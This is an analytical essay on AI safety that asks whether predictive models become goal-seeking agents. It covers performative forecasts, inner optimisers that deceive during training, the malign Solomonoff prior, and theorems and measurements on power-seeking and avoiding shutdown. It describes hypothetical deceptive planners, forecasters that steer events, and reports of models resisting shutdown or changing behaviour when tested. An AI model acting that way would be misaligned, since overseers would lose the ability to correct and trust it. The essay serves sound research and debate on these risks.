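These failures are not very reassuring if someone can fix them with little work once the predictor exists. Some fixes need no training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary program can run an algorithm that a model has written, so the model doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. In the button game, a short program could read the model's calculated values and press the button with the highest one. If the calculations stayed as accurate, the share of correct presses would rise from about 22 percent to 87 percent.

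Schmied and colleagues tried an even simpler addition, which made the agent press every button once before choosing for itself. With it, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB. They also trained models on 32,000 games played by UCB, and these models matched it. Imitation worked because UCB's choices depend only on the rewards so far, which the model was given, whereas the stock trader's imitator lacked some of the information the trader used.

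A good enough predictor may need little planning. For example, the program that set the upper standard in Deb and Krishnan's test simulates about 200 possible futures each week, tries a short list of orders and precautions in each, and picks the cheapest option. But it starts with exact probabilities and a complete account of what everything costs, and developers rarely have either.

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. Schmied and colleagues used it to train the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, rewarding reasoning that led to good results. The smaller model's average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. The training all ran on a single server with eight processors, far less hardware than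 it takes to train a large language model from scratch.

The gains in the button game were smaller. With ten buttons, training increased the share of buttons that the smaller model tried by 12 percentage points, but the model still explored too little. In one comparison the 9-billion-parameter model did worse after training, possibly because exploring loses more reward than it gains in only 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues say that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap on the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, so the smaller models' better play is only indirect evidence for this.

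*PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a similar game with three buttons. When its calculations were correct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as an agent for reading research papers acted on them 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The calculations were correct in only 16.5 percent of steps for the agent and 13.7 percent for Qwen. The improvement is modest, and the agent was trained for a different task.

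Sinha and colleagues report the largest difference. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add only a handful of numbers correctly in a single reply, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, could add more than 100. Part of this gain comes from the written reasoning alone, which also helped models without that training. Qwen3 models with the same kind of training stayed accurate even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier record helped models that didn't reason first, so a small change to the surrounding software fixed some of the problem.

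A predictor therefore seems easy to turn into a controller for tasks in which feedback is quick and failure is harmless. The padlock game is further evidence of this. A model that never saw the experts' games opened the lock in only 0.05 percent of attempts after 4,000 rounds of training, while the model with 2,000 rounds of prediction and 2,000 of practice opened it in 17 percent. Prediction accounted for most of that model's success, though practice made up half of its training.

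Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave delusions and incoherence in a model to limit what it can do as an agent. That might be useful inside a company that controls all further training, but it would be a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

A good predictor is harder to turn into a good controller when practice is slow or hard to repeat. An agent that makes 50 decisions in a game, with 500 words or word fragments of reasoning for each, produces up to 25,000 per game, and Schmied and colleagues found that generating them could take most of the training time. Repetition is also easier for some tasks than for others. A developer can let a model attack practice computers a million times but can't hold a million elections for it to practice on. Some methods also need several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy in a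 simulation but often impossible outside one.

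## Whether a strong predictor comes to influence the world

Turning a predictor into a good controller takes extra work, particularly when practice is slow or failure has serious consequences. But a predictor might gain unintended influence. It might need to act to predict well, or its forecasts might change the events they describe. Training might also produce a planner inside it, or lead it to copy the aims of the people whose writing it learned from. People who want to build predictors without goals have replies to all these worries, though some replies are much better than others.

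### Experiments and choices about what to compute

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires planning, both to run experiments and to choose what to think about. More thought about old data can't settle every question. In an earlier example, a drug's risk of liver damage is 40 percent under one theory and zero under another, equally plausible one, so an ideal predictor would estimate 20 percent, however much computing power it had. If ten patients then took the drug without liver damage, the estimate would fall to about 0.2 percent. A system that could arrange such trials would predict better than one with a fixed dataset, but it would have to act on patients to do so.

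In the Scientist AI design, the predictor does not act itself. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, people or inspectable program code can gather new information, which the predictor then treats as evidence. A learned component may choose which databases to search, but its developers should count a search as a success only if it improves the predictor's fit to the evidence, regardless of its other effects.

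This reply holds. A predictor with a fixed dataset can report its uncertainty accurately, and 20 percent is the right answer until somebody runs the trial. But it will learn more slowly than a system that runs its own experiments. It also can't learn from practice which experiments are worth running, because the design excludes training on the results of its own actions. And people would have to refuse some informative experiments, such as releasing a modified virus, which might be the quickest way to find out how far it spreads.

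Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct an argument that Yudkowsky made in 2008. According to this argument, a very good predictor needs some process that directs its attention by choosing what to compute, and the goal of that process is an accurate answer. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the process would try to take control of them.

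Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process must have some model of what its choices do. In the simplest model, a choice affects only the calculation in progress. A more complex model would also trace each choice through a physical computer to the outside world. The process has only observed effects inside the calculation, so the simple model explains everything it has observed and gives it no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world. A predictor of human affairs would contain a lot of information about computers and power stations, but Cohen and Hutter point out that this information doesn't link those things to the process's choices, and adding that link makes the model more complex.

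The argument is persuasive for a sealed calculation, although it relies on an informal judgement about which model is simpler. It also requires that the process's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation. If the process also picks laboratory tests, its data include such effects, and the simple model no longer fits them. Letting a predictor run experiments therefore weakens the best argument that its choice of computations is harmless.

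### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family who buy more books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a student's success. Predictions about people often have effects like this, even when the predictor has no goal.

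Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank can't pay them all. If the forecast is below 30 percent, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 30 percent or higher, enough withdraw their money to raise the chance to 60 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 60 percent are both self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once published.

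The expected log loss is 0.29 bits for the 5 percent forecast and 0.97 bits for the 60 percent one. If the newspaper tries two versions of the AI and keeps the one with the lower loss, it will keep the version that publishes 5 percent. In this case, the more predictable outcome also happens to be better for the customers. If an alarming forecast instead made a run 97 percent likely, its expected loss would be only 0.19 bits, and the newspaper would keep the version that causes runs. The newspaper is selecting for low performative risk, the term *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses for the expected loss on data that the model's own deployment has influenced.

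Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run in which customers react more gradually. The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The paper proves that, among self-consistent forecasts, one between two others never scores best, which rules out 60 percent. It also proves that the best-scoring forecast of all is generally not self-consistent. Applying log loss to their formula for the customers' reactions gives these results:

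| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 0.44 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 bits |

The best possible forecast is about 97 percent. A forecaster optimized only for its score would exaggerate slightly, which would make a run almost certain.

A different scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rule must then penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They prove that no rule can keep the best-scoring forecast this close to the truth for questions with three or more possible answers.

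These results describe what maximises a score, but a trained predictor may not maximise it in this way. Suppose the newspaper sets each new forecast to the frequency of runs that followed the previous forecast. In the gradual example, a forecast that starts at 59 percent drifts down to 10, and one that starts at 61 drifts up to 90. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could be safer because it doesn't select among self-consistent forecasts for any purpose. But it doesn't avoid the bad ones either, so whether a run becomes likely depends on the starting forecast.

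*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways score-seeking could still arise. Developers might keep whichever copies of a model perform best, or competition between companies might have the same effect. A trained network might also search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Training on historical data would not discourage this, because a new forecast can't affect a bank run that happened in 1930. Reporting the true probability and reporting whatever will score best give the same answers about the past and differ only after deployment.

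We can only guess whether networks would learn the second rule. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explored such problems through a story about a forecasting machine. In response, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) pointed out that a machine trying to predict its own next prediction would have to simulate itself, and that simulation would contain another, without end. A machine might avoid this by using only a rough model of itself. Maxwell later argued, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a predictor could make self-fulfilling forecasts merely because it believed that extremely accurate predictors exist.

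### Who chooses the forecast

Consequence-invariant training rules out the newspaper's trial of two versions, because the effects of published forecasts would decide which version is kept. The Scientist AI design also treats publication as an intervention. The predictor has to answer questions such as "If the newspaper publishes 20 percent, how likely is a run?" In the simpler bank example, the probability of a run is 5 percent if the newspaper publishes 5 or 20 percent, and 60 percent if it publishes 60 percent. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor never has to choose between the two futures.

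Separate software then looks for forecasts that would be correct if published. If it finds several, it chooses one by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If it finds none, it can choose the forecast that would be closest to correct.

This is a good answer to the worry that a predictor will secretly select an easy future. Training on these questions also helps with the ambiguity of historical data, since the predictor must answer correctly even about forecasts that would score badly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests including small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes.

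But whoever writes the criteria still chooses between 5 and 60 percent. A newspaper that publishes 5 percent to prevent a bank run is steering its readers, even though the forecast is honest. Most people would probably approve, but if the bank is badly managed, the reassuring forecast may also persuade customers to leave their savings there. People can at least read written criteria and argue about them.

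The protection also depends on developers keeping to the rule over many generations of models. The design reasonably allows them to add the observed effects of one predictor's forecasts to the training data for the next, which needs to learn how people react to forecasts. But if a company also keeps whichever design performed best in use, it is selecting for influence again, though more slowly.

The mathematical version of consequence-invariance also has a gap. In an example from the same paper, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could guide the marker towards a chosen spot with perfectly accurate forecasts. The condition rules out guiding it from both sides towards a point five steps to the right of zero, because the predictor would have to treat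 the mirror-image point the same way. But it permits guiding the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

Tests of accuracy wouldn't reveal this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass very strict tests of calibration, which check whether events happen as often as predicted. In some of its examples, the predictions match the probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in what happens.

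Another remedy is to make forecasts conditional on what people do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a government that orders social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50 percent chance of many Covid cases. A high forecast is then wrong because distancing keeps cases low, and a low forecast is wrong because the government does nothing and cases rise. No single probability is correct, but a forecast of few cases with distancing and many without it is correct whatever the government does.

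Asking for a separate forecast for each option works well when one decision-maker has a few clear options. It is harder to apply to a bank run, which consists of the reactions of thousands of customers. It can also create bad incentives, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an expert can sometimes score better by misreporting when the forecasts determine the decision.

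Most of the evidence on performative prediction comes from proofs and simulations with invented reactions. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, with 948 random sets of reactions and five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) is about using interventions to detect such influence in real prediction tasks, such as those in healthcare, where an outcome may depend on the prediction as well as on the person's characteristics. An intervention could show that changing a prediction changes what happens to a patient. To show that a predictor chose its forecasts because of this effect, researchers would also have to vary how much influencing the outcome would improve its score.

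### Planners that form inside a predictor

A network that searches for the best-scoring forecast is one example of an inner optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls it "mesa-optimisation" when a trained model is itself an optimiser. The model's goal might differ from the one its developers trained it for.

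The most worrying version involves deception. Suppose a network learns to predict what people would write, but also contains a planner with an unrelated goal. The planner works out that it is in training and that a bad prediction would cause training to change the network. It therefore lets the network predict accurately until deployment, then uses the outputs to pursue that goal. Tests during training would not distinguish this network from one that only predicts.

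Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues say only that deception might happen, and that their examples involve reinforcement learning rather than prediction. They add two objections. First, a planner that exists only to improve predictions has no need to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation, so it may never consider waiting for deployment. Second, while it waits, it only has to approve the output of the part of the network that makes the predictions. Cohen and Hutter write that "A rock could do that," so training should replace the planner with something simpler or reuse its parameters for better predictions.

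The second objection is strong if the planner and the predicting part are separate. It is weaker if they overlap, because predicting generals and chess players may require the same machinery that the planner uses. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would still gradually remove whatever serves only the hidden goal. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design, and neither side has a theorem about what training produces.

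As a further defence, the Scientist AI design makes the predictor show its reasoning as statements whose probabilities people can check. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that an inner optimiser might still produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It relies on the argument that such coordinated errors are rare, but that argument has only informal support for real networks.

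### Strategic agents in Solomonoff induction

Even an ideal predictor might be open to manipulation. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction could give a lot of weight to programs that contain strategic agents. It favours short programs, and some of these simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings might evolve. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) points out that Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, produces rich behaviour.

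Such beings might realise that somebody elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could arrange for part of their universe to output the same data the predictor has seen, so that their program keeps its weight. At a critical moment they would output something false that served their interests. A story in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* puts humanity in their position. Our descendants discover that all of physics fits into a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with only 22 states, and begin to wonder who might be running it.

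Whether this matters depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose an honest program that describes our world and locates the data in it takes 1,000 bits. If the shortest program containing strategic beings takes 1,020 bits, it gets about a millionth of the honest program's weight. If it takes 980 bits, it gets about a million times the honest program's weight. Even then, it could add only about 20 bits to the predictor's total log loss before the honest program outweighed it. But one confident false prediction could add all 20 bits, and the beings would choose the moment when it did the most damage.

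Cohen and Hutter think the strategic program would be longer. The beings have to choose which world to imitate and which data within it. They are unlikely to choose exactly the right ones, so specifying that choice takes many bits. A program without beings could make the same choice directly, for instance by picking at random from "worlds worth manipulating". It would need those bits too, but it wouldn't have to describe the beings or their plan.

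Defenders of Christiano's argument doubt that "worth manipulating" can be specified in so short a program. Intelligent beings could work out for themselves which worlds matter, whereas the direct program has to contain a definition. Nobody has calculated the lengths, so both sides are relying on conjecture. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before, because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth still has many reservations. One commenter on the essay expects the argument to fail once somebody tries to formalise it.

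The argument also doesn't apply directly to current AI, because no existing network could simulate the evolution of a civilisation while predicting the next word. But *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction, so limits on computing power may not remove it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replies that a predictor can model malicious agents without being one. If an explanation involving such an agent became likely, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. The reply is fair if the explanation openly describes the agent and its plans. It is less convincing for Christiano's case, because the beings would also choose what their program outputs when someone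 asks about harm. The safety theorem doesn't resolve this objection, since it assumes that the ideal predictor is safe behind the guardrail.

### Goals absorbed from human text

A more familiar risk is that a model trained to continue human writing will imitate human goals. People want to stay alive, win arguments and make money, and a model that predicts their writing well has to predict how they pursue those goals. If someone lets the model act on the text it produces, it may behave as though it had the same goals.

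Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person, and a more accurate imitator should be less likely to do it. They defend this against several objections. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" might be simpler to learn than "achieve X as a person would". They answer that a predictor able to take over the world should also be able to tell the two apart, because people in its data almost never plan perfectly.

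Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own text as a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would contain no working plan. Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate people reasoning about how to achieve their goals must itself be able to reason this way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a model can work out a plan inside a simulation without carrying it out, just as it may correctly predict a swindler's emails without sending any.

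These replies are strong against the claim Cohen and Hutter set out to refute, that a faithful imitator would cause human extinction. They are less reassuring about smaller harms, since people have emptied bank accounts and overthrown governments, and a company can run thousands of copies of an imitator at once. Developers also seldom stop at faithful imitation, and the argument from human limits weakens with each step away from it. In the three-cards game, for example, retraining on successful games moved the agent further and further from the players it had learned from.

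Current experiments don't isolate imitation well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites recent studies in which language models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks, or changed their behaviour when they detected a test. But companies usually train such models further after teaching them to predict text, often by rewarding answers that people like. The behaviour could come from either stage or both. Comparing the same model before and after the further training would be more informative.

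The Scientist AI's training data present most text as claims by its author, partly to discourage the AI from imitating human writers. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explains that someone could still recover ordinary text prediction by asking the AI how likely the author was to write each possible next word. Anyone who repeatedly sampled a word from those probabilities and acted on the resulting text would again have a system that imitates people, including their aims.

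## Which measure explains power-seeking

A predictor that imitates people might seek power because people do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 made a more general argument that an agent with almost any goal would seek power, wherever the goal came from. The agent will probably be better able to achieve its goal if it survives, gathers resources and stops others from changing that goal. Researchers call these intermediate goals instrumentally convergent because agents with very different final goals would all pursue them.

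*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that most of these goals are forms of power. Money, information and reasoning ability help an agent achieve more of what it wants, and it has to keep existing to achieve anything. Power-seeking therefore seems to be a matter of control, but it also takes prediction, because the agent has to foresee that the money or information will be useful.

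Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. An argument that AI threatens humanity has to show that AI systems would want power on that scale and accept the harm involved in getting it.

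### Counting goals at a fork

Alexander Turner and colleagues state the claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They consider many possible goals and ask what a perfect agent would do under most of them.

Suppose an agent must turn left or right. Turning left puts it in a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. Turning right leads to a hallway, where it must choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. A goal assigns each state a reward, drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. The agent's discount factor, γ, is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one round's delay. If γ is close to 1, the best choice depends almost entirely on the rewards of the final states. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so turning right is best for 3/4 of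 goals.

The reason is a symmetry between goals. Suppose the four final states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 give the 10 to the state on the left and 18 give it to one of the three rooms on the right. Whenever a goal makes turning left best, swapping the left state's reward with that of any of the three rooms gives a goal that makes turning right best.

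Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They conclude that, for agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, most goals favour not staying in any one state forever. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room, since it can leave again. But an agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so most goals favour avoiding it altogether.

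An agent that looks less far ahead has a weaker preference for turning right. At the fork, turning right is best for 1/2 + γ/4 of goals, which is about 75 percent when γ is 0.99 and 62.5 percent when it is 0.5. When γ is 0, the agent compares only the hallway with the state on the left, and the share is 50 percent.

POWER, the measure in the theorem, is how well a perfect agent could do from a state s, averaged over goals:

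POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (highest expected total reward from s − reward for s itself).

The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per round. The state on the left has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects one reward over and over, and that reward averages 1/2. The hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. (The match with the 3/4 of goals that favour turning right is special to rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1.)

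Perfect agents don't always choose the action that gives them the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is best for two thirds of goals. Similarly, suppose one train goes to a hub with connections to three cities, while another goes more directly to a station that serves only two of them. The hub offers more choice, but it is a detour for every traveller whose favourite city is one of those two.

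### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Empowerment, the most information an agent's actions could carry into its later observations, gives the same ranking at the fork. The agent in the hallway can reach three rooms, so its empowerment is log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while in the state on the left it is log2 1 = 0. Turner (2022) nevertheless considers POWER the better measure in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes two kinds of case in which the two measures differ.

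In some environments, empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of horizon. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms but must return to the hall after each visit. After one step it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it can only be in the hall, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows. POWER converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the hall, with an average reward of 1/2, and half in its preferred room, with an average of 2/3.

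The other kind concerns combinations of choices. Suppose a tourist picks one of two restaurants for lunch and then one of two hotels for the night. In one town, each restaurant is on the road to a different hotel, so choosing a restaurant also determines the hotel. In another town, the tourist can reach either hotel from either restaurant. In both towns, the tourist can reach two places at lunchtime and two at night, so empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But only the second town lets every tourist have both the restaurant and the hotel they prefer. If the ratings of the places are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best plan earns an average total of 1.23 in the first town and 1.33 in the second.

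Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by counting whole sequences of states. The tourist would then have 1 bit in the first town and 2 in the second. A deeper difference is that empowerment counts every outcome the agent can tell apart, even if no likely goal concerns it. A person in a room with eight light switches has 8 bits of empowerment, but little POWER if the likely goals have nothing to do with lights. POWER therefore explains better why an agent would want options. But to use it, someone has to decide which goals are likely. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER.

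Both measures can also count power that an agent doesn't know how to use. A reader could buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, there are two final states on the left, both easy to reach. There are three on the right, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number.

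With rewards drawn as before and a γ close to 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach the three easy states, and would rise to 5/6 if it learned to reach all five. Its situation stays the same, so the increase comes from knowing more about what its actions do. Knowledge also changes which direction offers more POWER. A perfect agent has more on the right, while an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions has more on the left.

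### From perfect agents to trained ones

The 2021 theorem assumes a perfect agent that can see the full state of its world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces perfection with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and he picks the outcome with the highest value. Any goal that leads him to die can be turned into two goals that lead him to survive, by swapping the value of death with that of either fruit. At least twice as many goals therefore lead to survival as to death.

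Many imperfect decision-makers meet the condition, including a program that picks one of the three outcomes at random and so survives two thirds of the time. This program needs no preferences, but it does need enough control to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a destination chosen at random, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

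Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which a player collects keys, swords and other items. An older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no change in the items' values could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room when the key there is worth more than a sword several rooms away, and leave when someone swaps the two values. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that the agents these methods produce will be more likely to seek power.

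However, "more likely" here means under more of the possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a reward used in training need not become the agent's goal. Training uses the reward to adjust the network, which may then pursue something else or have no single goal. Turner has since called it misguided to reason about AI from optimal policies, though he still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into agents with goals of their own.

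Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. Several goals usually fit an agent's behaviour in training. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the end of the level, an agent that learns to reach it may want the coin or just want to get to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of these goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

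Rewards for states the agent never visited can't have affected its behaviour in training, so we can swap them with one another and the goal will still fit the training data. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could return to repeatedly makes avoiding shutdown best. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75 percent for three states and 99 percent for 99 states.

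The proof requires a far-sighted agent, a finite world and rewards that are never negative, since an agent might prefer to stop if every extra round brought a negative reward. It also requires that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in its training. The assumption of a random goal is the most doubtful, because networks usually respond to new situations much as they did to similar old ones. Krakovna and Kramar show what would follow if training gave us no information about an agent's preferences in new situations. In practice it gives us some, though perhaps not enough.

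### What the counting can't settle

Thorstad uses an example to show how much depends on the list of states. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. At the fork, splitting the state on the left into ten would cut the share of goals that favour turning right from 75 percent (3/4) to about 23 percent (3/13). Either developers have a very easy way to keep AI harmless, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, in which case we learn little by counting them.

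The second answer is much more believable, and it shows how heavily the result depends on drawing the rewards independently. If the ten states on the left always all have the same reward, the share goes back to 3/4. Most goals anyone would give an AI plausibly concern the world outside Dreamland, but that is a claim about which goals are likely, and no symmetry between goals can establish it.

Thorstad also doubts that swapped goals describe agents that could easily have existed. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him prefer robbery, but he could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of bad rearrangements of his values without making it any easier for him to have become a bad person.

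An agent can also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted perfect agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They cite game experiments in which agents behaved like adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. But they say there is no formal account yet of when an agent that seeks POWER for itself takes it from others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, agrees that agents may tend to keep their options open, but adds that disempowering people could reduce those options because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

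Tarsney defends the part of the original claim that says power is useful for most goals. But this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because we can't always rank its options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, running a shipping company and running a newspaper would each give an AI opportunities that the other wouldn't. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve any goal. If so, the claim is least predictive for systems with modest means and most predictive for a system close to dominance, which people would have the least chance to correct.

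### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

In all these arguments, power is a means to something else. Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal agent would also seek power for its own sake. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of the ideal agent AIXI that predicts its own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that correctly predicted its past actions. It estimates the reward each action would lead to if it then behaved as the mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Under suitable conditions, its expected reward approaches AIXI's.

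Hayashi and Takahashi add a term for the divergence between this mixture and the best possible policy, which is zero when the two match. They connect it to a standard method for estimating empowerment when an exact calculation is too hard. In their derivation,

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − divergence.

As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero. The paper infers that the estimate is then at its maximum, and that an ideal agent therefore maximises empowerment.

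The equation doesn't support that inference. When the divergence is zero, the estimate equals the true empowerment of the agent's current state, which may be low. Suppose the agent at the fork gets its highest reward in the state on the left, so it goes there and stays. If the divergence falls from 0.5 bits to zero, the estimated empowerment rises from −0.5 bits to 0, though the true empowerment of that state was 0 all along. The agent could have had 1.58 bits by turning right into the hallway, but it had no reason to give up the higher reward on the left.

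The derivation also uses the same action probabilities for empowerment and for the best policy. Empowerment is calculated with the probabilities that make the actions carry as much information as possible, whereas the best policy's probabilities maximize reward. An agent that always takes the best action conveys no information by its choice, even if its empowerment is high.

Hayashi and Takahashi also make a more modest, verbal argument. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the one where it has more possible actions, since it may discover something valuable there. This is true of an agent rewarded for empowerment, and often of AIXI too, but AIXI explores only because it might get more reward later, so power is again a means. They also warn that even an AI scientist that cares only about the truth might seek control. The worry is reasonable,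 since experiments need laboratories and computers, but it is an ordinary case of instrumental convergence.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models express such aims. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of its later training. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, for instance by checking a sum or running code.

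Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios, which gave it opportunities to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack computers or deceive people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning of this kind.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
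| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate peaked early and ended below where it began. It should have kept rising if training an AI to earn reward simply made it more inclined to seek power. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5 percent after imitation training to 22.4 percent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks sums gives a model little incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone. That would fit the theorems, which concern goals that depend on what happens over a long future.

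The peak is less certain than the decline. A second model that judged the same answers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 percent of them for the final version but on only 55 percent at step 200. The decline could also be due to the length limit on answers, which was 1,024 words or word fragments. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at greater length, so the later versions may have reached the limit before they described what they would do.

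The study also measures only what models write. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise a bad plan, but other models have stated the right answer in simple games and then done something else. Likewise, a model that wrote about evading shutdown might never try it.

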